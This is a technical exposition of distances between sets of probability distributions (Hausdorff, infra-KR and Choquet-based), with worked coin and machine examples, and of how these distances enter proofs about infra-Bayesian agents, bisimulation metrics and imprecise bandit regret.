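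We can recover a credal set from its worst-case values h(f), as the set of all μ with μ(f) ≥ h(f) for every continuous payoff f. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, show that on a compact space a countable list of payoffs is enough to recover the set, and they characterise which lists of values can come from a credal set. For a coin, a bet on heads and a bet on tails are enough, because their worst-case values determine the lowest and highest probability of heads.

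### The Hausdorff distance

Two sets of beliefs are close in the Hausdorff sense if every member of each set is close to some member of the other. With W1 as the distance between members, the Hausdorff distance between C and C′ is the larger of

max over μ in C of min over ν in C′ of W1(μ, ν)

and the same expression with C and C′ swapped.

Let C contain the coins whose probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and let C′ contain those between 0.5 and 0.8. If heads and tails are at distance 1, the KR distance between two coins is the difference in their probabilities of heads. The coin in C furthest from C′ has probability 0.4, which is 0.1 away from 0.5. The coin in C′ furthest from C has probability 0.8, which is 0.2 away from 0.6. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these, 0.2. The smallest distance between members would not distinguish C from C′, because it is zero whenever two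 sets overlap.

The worst-case value of a bet on tails is 0.4 under C and 0.2 under C′, which is the same gap of 0.2. For a bet on heads, the worst-case value is 0.4 under C and 0.5 under C′, and the difference of 0.1 is the distance from 0.4 to C′.

One extreme member can determine the distance. If we add to C a coin that always lands heads, we must also add every coin with a probability of heads between 0.6 and 1 to keep the set convex, and the new set is 0.4 away from the old one. This sensitivity suits an agent that cares about the worst case, because the worst case can depend on that one member.

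*Convergence and Bound Computation for Chance Constrained Distributionally Robust Models* (2024) uses the same distance in operations research to compare a set of distributions with an approximation built from samples. In these models, a decision has to perform well under every distribution in the set.

If both sets are the mixtures of finitely many distributions, we can compute the distance by linear programming. Because C′ is convex, the distance from μ to C′ is a convex function of μ, so its maximum over C occurs at an extreme point of C. For each extreme point of C, one linear program finds the nearest member of C′, with the mixture weights and the transport plan as unknowns. We then do the same for the extreme points of C′, with the two sets swapped.

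### A duality theorem for credal sets

Kosoy and Appel define the distance between two hypotheses by their worst-case values instead. Their infra-KR distance is

sup over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖),

where f ranges over the bounded Lipschitz functions, Lip(f) is the smallest Lipschitz constant of f, and ‖f‖ is its largest absolute value. For two single distributions, this is the bounded KR distance.

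For credal sets we can simplify the formula. Dividing f by a positive number divides h(f) and h′(f) by the same number, so we can rescale any large f until it is 1-Lipschitz with values in [−1, 1]. The infra-KR distance is then the largest value of |h(f) − h′(f)| over these functions. Suppose from now on that no two outcomes are more than 2 apart, so that the bounded KR distance equals W1. (Otherwise the argument works with the bounded distance in place of W1.) Then, on a compact space,

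Hausdorff distance between C and C′ = sup over 1-Lipschitz f of |h(f) − h′(f)|.

Let r be the Hausdorff distance. To show that the right-hand side is at most r, take a 1-Lipschitz f and a member μ of C with μ(f) = h(f). Some ν in C′ is within r of μ, so h′(f) ≤ ν(f) ≤ h(f) + r. By symmetry, h(f) ≤ h′(f) + r.

For the other direction, choose μ in C whose distance to C′ is r, swapping the names of the sets if necessary. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality,

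r = min over ν in C′ of max over f of [ν(f) − μ(f)].

Here each ν may have its own best test function, but we need one f that works against all of C′ at once. The minimax theorem provides it. The expression in brackets is linear in ν and in f, C′ is convex and compact, and so is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions that vanish at a base point. We can therefore swap the minimum and the maximum:

r = max over f of [h′(f) − μ(f)].

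Since μ(f) ≥ h(f), the f that attains this maximum satisfies h′(f) − h(f) ≥ r.

Caprio and colleagues give a shorter proof of the formula. They subtract a fixed distribution from both sets, which turns them into convex sets of signed measures with total mass zero. They then apply a general formula for convex sets in a normed space, based on a representation that Lars Hörmander developed in 1955. Their version uses best-case rather than worst-case values, but replacing f by −f converts one to the other.

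Convexity is essential. The set that contains only the two certainties, heads and tails, has the same worst-case values as the set of all coins. But the fair coin is ½ away from both certainties, so the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is ½.

### Hypotheses with guaranteed utility

A general infradistribution contains pairs (m, b), and h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + b over these pairs. The distance between two pairs is ‖m − m′‖ + |b − b′|, where ‖·‖ is the bounded KR norm. This distance gives a Hausdorff distance between hypotheses. Rescaling f no longer works, because multiplying f by a constant scales m(f) but not b, so the formula divides by at least 1. Otherwise, a negligible difference in value on a tiny payoff could produce a large distance.

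Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 42 states that the two distances are still within a factor of 2 of each other:

Hausdorff ≤ infra-KR ≤ 2 · Hausdorff.

The first inequality is harder to prove. A unit test function is a 1-Lipschitz function with values in [−1, 1]. Let D be the infra-KR distance. A pair (m, b) in the first hypothesis gives a function ψ(f) = m(f) + b that is never below h. We need a pair in the second hypothesis whose function ψ′ is never below h′ and stays within D of ψ on all unit test functions. We find this pair by separating two convex sets.

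1. Plot values against payoffs. The graph of ψ′ has to stay above everything that lies below h′, and above everything that lies more than D below ψ at a unit test function. Let A be the convex hull of these two regions.
2. Let B be the region at least D above ψ at the unit test functions. The graph of ψ′ must not rise above the bottom of B. If A and B don't overlap, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a hyperplane between them, which is the graph of a suitable ψ′.
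3. Suppose they do overlap, at a payoff f. Then f = p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂, where f and f₁ are unit test functions, f₂ may be larger, and p < 1. Comparing the values on both sides gives h′(f₂) − h(f₂) > D(1 + p)/(1 − p).
4. But f₂ = (f − p·f₁)/(1 − p), so its Lipschitz constant and its largest absolute value are at most (1 + p)/(1 − p). By the definition of D, h′(f₂) − h(f₂) is then at most D(1 + p)/(1 − p), which is a contradiction.

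The factor of 2 in the other inequality is unnecessary. Let r be the Hausdorff distance, and let M be the largest of 1, Lip(f) and ‖f‖. If a pair (m, b) nearly attains h(f), some pair (m′, b′) in the other hypothesis is within about r of it. Replacing (m, b) with (m′, b′) changes the value of f by at most M‖m − m′‖ + |b − b′|, which is at most about M·r because M ≥ 1. So |h(f) − h′(f)|/M is at most r, and the two distances are equal for general hypotheses too.

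### Completeness and compactness

Facts about worst-case values are often easier to prove with sets, and because the two distances are equivalent, Kosoy and Appel can switch between sets and worst-case values. They use this equivalence to show that the space of infradistributions is complete, meaning that every Cauchy sequence of hypotheses converges to a hypothesis. The space of signed measures is not complete under the KR norm.

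Completeness helps when an agent updates a hypothesis repeatedly. Suppose that at each step someone either leaves a coin as it is or tosses it again, each with probability ½, and that a toss lands heads with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the probability that the coin shows heads was between a and b before a step, it is between a/2 + 0.2 and b/2 + 0.3 after it. Starting from complete ignorance, the interval shrinks from [0, 1] to [0.2, 0.8], then to [0.3, 0.7], and converges to [0.4, 0.6]. The Hausdorff distance from that limit halves at every step. Caprio and colleagues prove a similar general result in continuous time. If all the admissible random processes bring distributions together in W1 at a common exponential rate, then credal sets come together at that rate too, and every starting set converges to the same limit.

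Over a compact space, the set of all credal sets is compact. Caprio and colleagues derive this from the standard fact that the closed subsets of a compact metric space form a compact space under the Hausdorff distance, after checking that a limit of convex sets is convex. For a coin, each credal set is an interval [a, b], which we can draw as a point in the triangle 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1. The distance between two intervals is the larger of the gap between their left ends and the gap between their right ends. Rounding each end to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 shows that every interval is within 0.1 of one of 15 intervals.

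General infradistributions need more conditions. Kosoy and Appel show that every sequence in a family of them has a convergent subsequence exactly when three conditions hold. First, the masses must have a common bound. Second, for every ε, a single compact set must contain all but at most ε of each measure's mass. Third, for every ε, there must be a single cutoff for b such that discarding the pairs above it, then restoring the standard form, moves each hypothesis by at most ε. On a compact space the second condition holds automatically, and credal sets meet the other two because their members have mass 1 and b = 0.

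As with single beliefs on a compact space, the choice of ground metric doesn't affect which sequences converge, as long as the metric is complete and gives the same topology. Existence proofs therefore don't depend on the discount factor in the history metric. Kosoy and Appel also describe the topology by its open sets, without a metric. The space of imprecise beliefs is complete and separable, so the theory allows it as a space of outcomes. This means an agent can hold an imprecise belief about which imprecise belief is right.

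The distance also simplifies the definition of a rule that assigns a hypothesis to each state, such as a hypothesis about the next observation. The theory often uses such rules, and the original definition placed several technical conditions on them. If a rule also satisfies the cutoff condition on every compact set of states, those conditions are equivalent to the rule being bounded and continuous in the infra-KR distance.

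### Convergence one payoff at a time

If hypotheses converge in the infra-KR distance, their worst-case values converge for every bounded continuous payoff. Kosoy and Appel warn that the converse fails, but it holds for single distributions on a compact space by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, and the same proof covers credal sets. Changing a payoff by at most ε everywhere changes its worst-case value by at most ε, so checking finitely many test functions is enough. Caprio and colleagues show that convergence on a countable dense set of payoffs implies Hausdorff convergence.

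The failure must therefore come from the guaranteed utility. We can see how in an example with one distribution μ and a cap on utility:

hₙ(f) = min(μ(f), n).

The hypothesis hₙ(f) = min(μ(f), n) comes from the two pairs (μ, 0) and (0, n). For any fixed bounded payoff f, the cap has no effect once n is large enough, so hₙ(f) converges to μ(f). But for a constant payoff c > n, the values under μ and hₙ differ by c − n. This difference divided by c approaches 1 as c grows, so the infra-KR distance between hₙ and μ is 1 for every n. In the set representation, the pair (0, n) is at distance 1 from (μ, n), the nearest pair in the limit set, because their masses differ by 1.

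The same thing happens if the outcome space has only one point, so the shape of the space doesn't cause it. The b terms grow without limit, which violates the cutoff condition. If the masses and the b terms stay below fixed bounds, the hypotheses on a compact space lie in a compact family, and convergence for every payoff does imply convergence in distance.

The cap doesn't affect an agent whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The infra-KR distance is too strict for such an agent, since it also compares payoffs that the agent can't receive.

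### Acting on a nearby set

Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff over a credal set, and every action's payoff is 1-Lipschitz. If two credal sets are at Hausdorff distance r, each action's worst-case expected payoff differs by at most r between them, so the highest worst-case expected payoff also differs by at most r.

As with single beliefs, an agent that picks its action using C when C′ is the right set loses at most 2r in worst-case value, twice the distance between the sets. It can lose the full 2r. For example, if C puts the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, bets on heads and tails are both worth 0.4, and the agent may choose heads. If C′ puts the probability between 0.3 and 0.5, at distance 0.1 from C, heads is worth 0.3 and tails 0.5, so the agent loses 0.2.

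The agent's choice can flip however small r is, so the distance limits the change in the expected payoff the agent can guarantee, but not the change in the expected payoff it actually gets. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure payment of 0.45 and a bet that pays 1 on heads. If it believes the probability of heads is between 0.449 and 0.9, it takes the sure payment. If it believes the probability is between 0.451 and 0.9, it takes the bet. The two sets are 0.002 apart, and the best worst-case value rises only from 0.45 to 0.451. But if the coin in fact lands heads with probability 0.9, which both sets allow, the agent's expected payoff is 0.45 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

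When the agent chooses a policy, the set of distributions over histories depends on that choice, but the same bounds hold if r is the largest Hausdorff distance over all policies and the utility is 1-Lipschitz in the history metric. We can also compare two policies under one hypothesis. If they agree for the first T steps, each environment gives them the same distribution over T-step prefixes, so their credal sets are within γ^T of each other. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets* uses this to show that a policy's credal set varies continuously with the policy, which is part of the proof that an optimal policy exists. Continuity would fail under total variation, because two deterministic policies that first differ after step T can produce distributions with no complete history in common.

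### Distances built on Choquet integrals

Another approach replaces a set of distributions by the lowest probability it gives to each event. Write P(A) for the minimum of μ(A) over the set. This lower probability is a capacity, which means that it runs from 0 for the impossible event to 1 for the whole space and never falls when an event grows. But it need not be additive. Gustave Choquet's integral generalises expected value to capacities. If f takes values between s and S, it is

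s + ∫ P(f ≥ t) dt, with t running from s to S.

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) defines the distance between two capacities as the largest difference between their Choquet integrals over a class of test functions. For ordinary probability distributions, the Choquet integral of a function is its expected value, so the definition gives the integral probability metrics, including W1.

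The Choquet integral of a lower probability is never above the worst-case expected value. The two are equal if the lower probability is 2-monotonic, which means that P(A or B) + P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) for all events A and B. If the lower probabilities of both credal sets are 2-monotonic and the test functions are 1-Lipschitz, the Choquet distance equals the Hausdorff distance, by the duality theorem for credal sets.

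One example is the contamination model from robust statistics, which mixes a known distribution μ with an arbitrary one, giving them weights 1 − ε and ε. The worst-case value of f is (1 − ε)μ(f) + ε·min f. If we contaminate μ and ν by the same ε, the ε·min f terms cancel when we subtract one worst-case value from the other, and both distances equal (1 − ε)·W1(μ, ν).

In general, the lower probability loses information because different credal sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities, an objection González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) raise in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*. For example, take the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 with the ordinary distance between numbers. Let L contain all distributions that give each outcome a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. Its extreme points are the six orderings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Let S contain only the mixtures of three of them: (0.2,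 0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2).

In both L and S, the probability of each outcome ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. Every other event is either the complement of a single outcome, impossible, or certain, so the two sets have the same lower and upper probabilities. The Choquet distance between them is therefore zero for every class of test functions. But for the payoff f(x) = x, the worst case in L is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with value 0.7, while the worst case in S is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), with value 0.8. The Choquet integral gives 0.7 for both, which is too pessimistic for S. The Hausdorff distance is 0.1. It is at least 0.1 because the two worst-case values differ by that much, and at most 0.1 because every extreme point of L is within 0.1 of some member of S.

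Computation is another difficulty. Chau and colleagues measure a classifier's uncertainty by the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event, and with K outcomes they need all 2^K events to compute it. They also give an upper bound on this gap that needs only K numbers, 1 minus the sum of the outcomes' lower probabilities. For L, the gap is 0.3 and the bound is 0.4. In their experiments, dropping the most uncertain predictions improved accuracy about as much when uncertainty was measured by the gap as when it was measured by the generalised Hartley measure, an established alternative that takes just as much computation. The bound still worked with 100 classes.

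Chau and colleagues also state that a Choquet version of the bounded Lipschitz metric captures convergence of Choquet integrals for every bounded continuous payoff. They derive this from a theorem that requires the test functions to be dense among all bounded continuous functions. That condition can't be right as stated, because a dense class contains arbitrarily large functions, which would make the distance between any two different capacities infinite. The bounded Lipschitz class isn't dense anyway. On a compact space, the result still follows from the Arzelà–Ascoli argument, because changing a payoff by at most ε changes its Choquet integral by at most ε.

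A Choquet integral can also replace the expected cost of a transport plan. Lorenzini, Petturiti and Vantaggi do this in *Optimal Transport in Dempster-Shafer Theory and Choquet-Wasserstein Pseudo-Distances* (2024) for belief functions, which spread a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes. Weight on a set represents evidence that the outcome is in that set. A plan moves weight from one set to another, and the cost per unit is either the shortest or the longest distance between a point of the first set and a point of the second. They call the resulting distances pessimistic and optimistic. Neither is a metric, as their examples with two outcomes at distance 1 show. In the table, ignorance means all the weight is on the set of both outcomes.

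| Beliefs about a coin | Pessimistic (shortest) | Optimistic (longest) | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of heads; certainty of tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignorance; certainty of heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignorance; ignorance | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pessimistic distance violates the triangle inequality because ignorance is at distance 0 from both certainties, which are 1 apart. Under the optimistic distance, ignorance is at distance 1 from itself.

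Both faults disappear if the cost of moving weight from one set to another is a metric between sets, an approach that Lorenzini and colleagues attribute to earlier work. If this metric is the Hausdorff distance between sets of outcomes, the transport cost is also an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance between the corresponding credal sets. The worst-case value of f under a belief function is the weighted average of the minimum of f over each set. If f is 1-Lipschitz, replacing one set with another changes this minimum by at most the Hausdorff distance between them, so the worst-case values differ by at most the cost of the transport plan.

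## How proofs about learning agents use the distance

Some proofs about learning agents use the KR distance only to determine which sequences of beliefs converge, so any ground metric with the same topology would work. In others, the distance appears in the assumptions or in the final bound, and the choice of ground metric matters.

### Why a best policy exists

An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss. If there are infinitely many policies, such a policy might not exist. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/n at step n. Waiting one more step always increases the prize, but an agent that never collects gets nothing, so no policy is best.

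An infra-Bayesian hypothesis about the environment is a causal law Λ, which comes from a set of environments and assigns a credal set Λ(π) to each policy π. This set contains the distributions over histories that π produces in those environments, along with their mixtures and limits. Let the loss L be a continuous function of the history with values between 0 and 1. The agent chooses π to minimise the largest expected loss μ(L) over all μ in Λ(π). With finitely many actions and observations, this minimum exists.

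1. The deterministic policies form a compact set. There are finitely many histories of each length, so every sequence of policies has a subsequence whose members agree for more and more steps.
2. As we saw, the credal sets of two policies that agree for the first T steps are within Hausdorff distance γ^T under the history metric.
3. If L is Lipschitz with constant K, the worst-case losses of these two policies differ by at most Kγ^T. Any continuous L is within ε of some Lipschitz function, so in general the difference is at most 2ε + Kγ^T, where K depends on ε. The worst-case loss is therefore continuous in the policy.
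4. A continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum.

The prize example violates the continuity assumption. As n grows, the histories in which the agent collects at step n converge to the history in which it never collects, but their values approach 1 while the limit has value 0.

Step 2 needs one bound that covers all the environments at once. Suppose environment k contains a button that works only during the first k steps, and pressing it while it works makes a bell ring forever. Policy π never presses the button, and policy πₙ presses it once, at step n. In any given environment k, the two policies produce the same observations once n is larger than k. But for every n, the bell rings under πₙ in all the environments with k ≥ n, so the two policies' sets of observation distributions stay at Hausdorff distance 1 under total variation. Under the KR distance, a bell that starts at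 step n adds at most γ^(n−1) to the distance in any environment, so the sets converge.

The value of γ matters only for working out how far ahead the agent has to plan. If L is 1-Lipschitz, the agent can follow an optimal policy for T steps, then act arbitrarily, and fall short of the optimum by at most γ^T. For γ = 0.9, planning 44 steps ahead keeps the shortfall below 0.01.

An agent with a prior over causal laws can learn, and the existence proof also works for such an agent because the bound in step 3 is the same for every law. The regret of a policy under a law is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves under that law. A countable collection of laws is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor, has regret that tends to zero under every law as the discount factor approaches 1.

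Suppose a prior gives every law in a learnable collection positive weight, and the agent uses an optimal policy for this prior at each discount factor. Its average regret under the prior is at most that of the family of policies that learns the collection, so it tends to zero. Under a law with prior weight w, the agent's regret is at most 1/w times this average, so it also tends to zero. The argument uses the distance only to guarantee that the optimal policies exist. The γ in the metric can stay fixed while the agent's discount factor rises, since every discounted loss is continuous under the same metric.

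### Stationary credal sets

In a Markov chain, the current state determines the distribution of the next one. In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Markov chains, each state x instead has a credal set K(x), and nature may choose a different member of it at every step. Kosoy and Appel assume that no two states are more than 1 apart, and that for some c < 1 and all states x and x′,

Hausdorff distance between K(x) and K(x′) ≤ c·d(x, x′).

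They prove that exactly one credal set is then stationary, meaning it stays the same when the chain takes a step, and that iterating from any credal set converges to it.

On a compact space, we can prove this with the duality theorem for credal sets. Let f be 1-Lipschitz, and let g(x) be the worst-case value of f over K(x). By the assumption, g is Lipschitz with constant c. Starting from a credal set C, the worst-case value of f after one step is the worst-case value of g over C. For two credal sets at Hausdorff distance r, these values differ by at most cr. This holds for every 1-Lipschitz f, so by duality the two sets are at most cr apart after the step. The space of credal sets is complete, so Banach's fixed-point theorem gives the result.

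For example, suppose a machine is either working or broken, and the two states are at distance 1. If it is working, the probability that it is broken tomorrow is between 0.1 and 0.2. If it is broken, that probability is between 0.4 and 0.7. The Hausdorff distance between these two intervals is 0.5, so c = 0.5. If the probability that the machine is broken today is between a and b, the probability that it is broken tomorrow is between 0.1 + 0.3a and 0.2 + 0.5b.

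| Day | Working at the start | Broken at the start | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.139 to 0.35 | 0.166 to 0.475 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.143 to 0.4 | 0.143 to 0.4 | 0 |

The interval converges, but the probability itself may not, because nature can keep moving it around between 1/7 and 0.4.

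If the machine instead switched state every day, c would be 1. A belief that started at certainty would alternate forever. Many credal sets would also be stationary, since switching leaves every interval centred on ½ unchanged.

The size of the distance matters here because a rule can shrink distances under one metric but not under another with the same topology. Suppose a chain has the states 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and moves from 0.75 to 0.25, from 0.25 to 0, and from 0 to itself. Under the ordinary distance between numbers, each step at least halves the distance between any two states. If we instead set the distance between every two different states to 1, then 0.75 and 0.25 move to 0.25 and 0, which are still at distance 1. The chain still converges to 0, but with this metric we can apply the theorem only after combining two steps into one.

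Requiring that no two states be more than 1 apart can cause a similar problem. Capping the metric at 1 preserves the topology, but a contraction may stop being one. On the real line, the rule that sends x to x/2 halves every distance. Under the capped metric, 0 and 4 are at distance 1, and so are their images, 0 and 2.

### Errors in a learned model

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state's distribution depends only on the current state s and the action a, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). Suppose an agent has a model that gives the right rewards but slightly wrong transitions, within ε in W1 of the true ones for every state and action. Let V(s) be a policy's expected discounted reward from state s, this time without the factor 1 − γ, and let V̂(s) be its value in the model. If V is Lipschitz with constant K, then

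|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γKε/(1 − γ).

To derive this, let P and P̂ be the true and modelled distributions of the next state, and let e be the largest difference between V and V̂. The immediate rewards cancel, so

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ[P(V) − P̂(V)] + γP̂(V − V̂).

By duality, the bracket is at most Kε in absolute value, and the last term is at most γe, so e ≤ γKε + γe. Solving for e gives the bound. The same argument works for the optimal values, since taking the maximum over actions can't increase the largest difference.

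Suppose a robot stands still at position x, measured in metres, and its reward at each step is x. Its model predicts a drift of one centimetre per step. With γ = 0.9, the true value is V(x) = 10x, so K = 10 and the bound is 0.9, which is exactly how much the model overestimates the value. The total variation distance between the true and predicted next positions is 1, so a bound based on total variation would be uninformative.

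An agent that plans with the model loses at most 2γKε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy if the optimal value function in the model is K-Lipschitz. The agent can check this condition without knowing the true environment.

The value function is Lipschitz if rewards and transitions vary gradually and the dynamics don't amplify small differences too quickly. Suppose that for each action, moving the current state by a distance x changes the reward by at most ax and the distribution of the next state by at most bx in W1. Then the optimal value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most a/(1 − γb) if γb < 1. If the dynamics double small differences at every step, then b = 2, and with γ = 0.9 we get γb = 1.8, so this result gives no bound.

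The model-error bound also holds for imprecise transitions, where the next-state distribution after each state and action can be any member of a credal set, regardless of which distributions are selected for other transitions. The derivation then uses worst-case values instead of expected values, and ε is measured by the Hausdorff distance between credal sets.

### Bisimulation metrics

Often there is no natural distance between states, or the value function isn't Lipschitz under the natural one. A bisimulation metric avoids this problem by deriving the distance from the MDP itself. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, give the definition that Ferns and colleagues introduced for MDPs in 2004:

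d(s, s′) = max over a of |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ·W_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a)),

where W_d is the KR distance with d as its ground metric. Two states are close if each action gives similar rewards and leads to similar distributions over states. The definition is circular, but it has a unique solution for γ < 1. If we start from any bounded d and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, the error shrinks by a factor of γ each time.

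The idea began with Markov chains, and *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) traces it to Desharnais and colleagues in 1999 and van Breugel and Worrell in 2001. Starting from modal logic, they compared states by the values of formulas from a certain grammar. The 2024 paper proves that these metrics are also optimal transport distances between the chains if the ground cost of two states is (1 − γ) times the difference between their labels. The labels are numbers that play the role of rewards.

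The optimal value function V\* is 1-Lipschitz under d, which *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) writes as |V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′). We can prove this by induction on value iteration, starting from zero. If the current estimate is 1-Lipschitz under d, its expected values after the same action from s and s′ differ by at most W_d, so the next estimate is 1-Lipschitz too. Under this metric, we can therefore take K = 1 in the model-error bound for optimal values.

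For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose that a "win" state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and a "lose" state gives 0 forever. The distance between them is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Two other states give no immediate reward. One leads to the win state with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and otherwise both lead to the lose state. The distance between these two states is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, which is also the difference between their values, 5.4 and 4.5.

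But the distance can be positive when the values are equal. Suppose one state gives a reward of ½ at every step, and another gives ½ now and then leads to winning or losing with equal probability. Both have value 5. The first state is at distance 5 from both winning and losing, so its distance from the second state is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The original metric also compares the same action in both states. If moving left gives a reward of 1 in one state and moving right gives a reward of 1 in its mirror image, the states are far apart although they are equally good. The lax bisimulation metric of Taylor and colleagues (2008) allows each action to match a different action in the other state, which makes this distance zero.

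*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares states of two different MDPs in the same way. This version can compare a model with the real environment even if they have different states, and it doesn't require choosing a ground metric first.

The definition also has a worst-case interpretation. The couplings of two distributions form a closed convex set, so they are a credal set on pairs of states, and the KR distance is the lowest expected distance over that set. We can therefore treat a pair of states as one state of a new decision problem. An agent picks an action and earns the difference in reward, and nature picks a coupling to keep the agent's future earnings low. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, proves that the bisimulation metric is the optimal value of a robust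 MDP, in which nature chooses the transitions from a set. We can therefore compute the metric by robust policy iteration, which runs in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. In Pérez's experiments, this was more efficient than the usual method of applying the definition repeatedly.

Zurek and colleagues use a similar game to define the metrics for γ = 1, where the equation may have many solutions. For example, if two states both give reward 0 forever, the equation becomes d = d, which any number satisfies, but the game has value 0. These metrics bound differences in optimal total reward. If the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, they also bound differences in relative value, the advantage of starting in one state over another. The metrics can be infinite, but Zurek and colleagues construct directed versions that stay finite in many of the MDPs where an agent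 can reach any state from any other.

The size of the distance matters completely in these results, because it is the bound on the difference in value.

### The norm behind imprecise bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that chooses an arm in each round and observes an outcome. Each arm has an unknown credal set, and nature can choose any distribution in it based on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret is the number of rounds times the highest worst-case reward of any arm, minus the agent's total expected reward.

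Kosoy's bounds use a norm on outcomes, which are points of a convex set D in a finite-dimensional space. The norm's unit ball is the smallest convex set that contains D and its mirror image −D. The distance between two points of D is then the largest difference between the values that an affine function from D to [−1, 1] can take at those points. If D is the set of distributions over finitely many basic outcomes, the norm is ℓ1, and the distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. This is twice the total variation distance, which is also the KR distance when any two distinct basic outcomes are at distance 2.

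Each hypothesis imposes linear conditions on the expected outcome of each arm. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and repeatedly plays the arm that is best under the most optimistic of them. When the average outcome is informative enough, the algorithm discards the hypotheses that don't fit it.

The proof uses the norm to bound how far the agent's average reward can fall below the promised worst case over a series of rounds with the same arm. Let F be the set of all points that satisfy the optimistic hypothesis's conditions, including points outside D. Suppose the average outcome is within η of a point p in F. Since the average lies in D, p is within η of D. But p might still be far from the overlap of F and D if the two sets meet at a shallow angle. Kosoy measures this angle by S, the smallest ratio of a point's distance from D to its distance from the overlap, over all points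 of F outside D. So p is within η/S of the overlap, and the average outcome is within η(1 + 1/S) of it. The reward is 1-Lipschitz in the norm and convex, so the agent's average reward falls short of the promised worst case by at most η(1 + 1/S).

If D is a disc of radius 1 and F is a line at distance 0.99 from its centre, S is at least 0.14, so the factor 1 + 1/S is at most about 8. As the line approaches a tangent, this lower bound on S falls to 0 and the upper bound on the factor grows without limit. Kosoy proves that any regret bound proportional to √N after N rounds must depend on S, with a coefficient that grows faster than (1/S)^a for every a < ½.

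For finitely many outcomes, Kosoy's bound is of order Z²(R/S)√(WN), ignoring logarithms. Here Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, W is the number of independent linear conditions, and R is the size of the largest hypothesis in a norm derived from the one on outcomes. Replacing ℓ1 with another KR distance would not change the √N, because all norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other. But it would change R and S, and the rewards would have to be Lipschitz in the new ground metric.

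The KR distance would cause a more serious problem with infinitely many outcomes, because the empirical distribution of n samples can converge in W1 as slowly as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. A proof that relied on this convergence would lose the √N rate. Kosoy avoids the problem by requiring a finite-dimensional outcome space. For example, if the only observation is a number t in [−1, 1], one can record it as the vector (t, t², …, tᵏ). The norm then compares the expected values of polynomials of degree at most k, whose sample averages converge at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

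Kosoy also obtains regret that grows only with log N if there is a gap g, meaning that whenever the agent plays a suboptimal arm because of a wrong hypothesis, the credal sets under the wrong and the true hypothesis are at least g apart. Here g bounds the smallest distance between members of the two sets, not the Hausdorff distance. The two sets of coins from the last section, with probabilities of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.8, have a positive Hausdorff distance, but they overlap. Nature can therefore use a probability of 0.55 forever, and the agent will never find out which hypothesis is true.

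### Regret and the Hellinger distance

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, develop a more general theory based on the squared Hellinger distance. For countably many outcomes it is

H²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(x)ν(x)).

It measures how quickly one can distinguish two distributions by observation. For n independent observations, the sum in the formula is raised to the n-th power, so distinguishing μ from ν takes on the order of 1/H² observations.

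The KR distance doesn't measure how easily observations can distinguish two beliefs. Certainty of 0 and certainty of 0.01 are only 0.01 apart in W1, but H² is 1 and a single exact observation distinguishes them. Between certainty of 0 and a belief that gives a 99% chance of 0 and a 1% chance of 100, W1 is 1 but H² is only 0.005. If the second belief is correct, it takes about 300 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing 100. A regret bound has to account for how long an agent can keep making a mistake before its observations reveal it.

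For sets, Appel and Kosoy use the one-sided Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a member of the first set to the nearest member of the second. If the agent believes a coin is fair, the distance from its belief to the model "the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6" is zero, because the model includes a fair coin. The distance from the model to the belief is positive, because the model also includes biased coins. This asymmetry is appropriate because no observations of a fair coin could refute the wider model.

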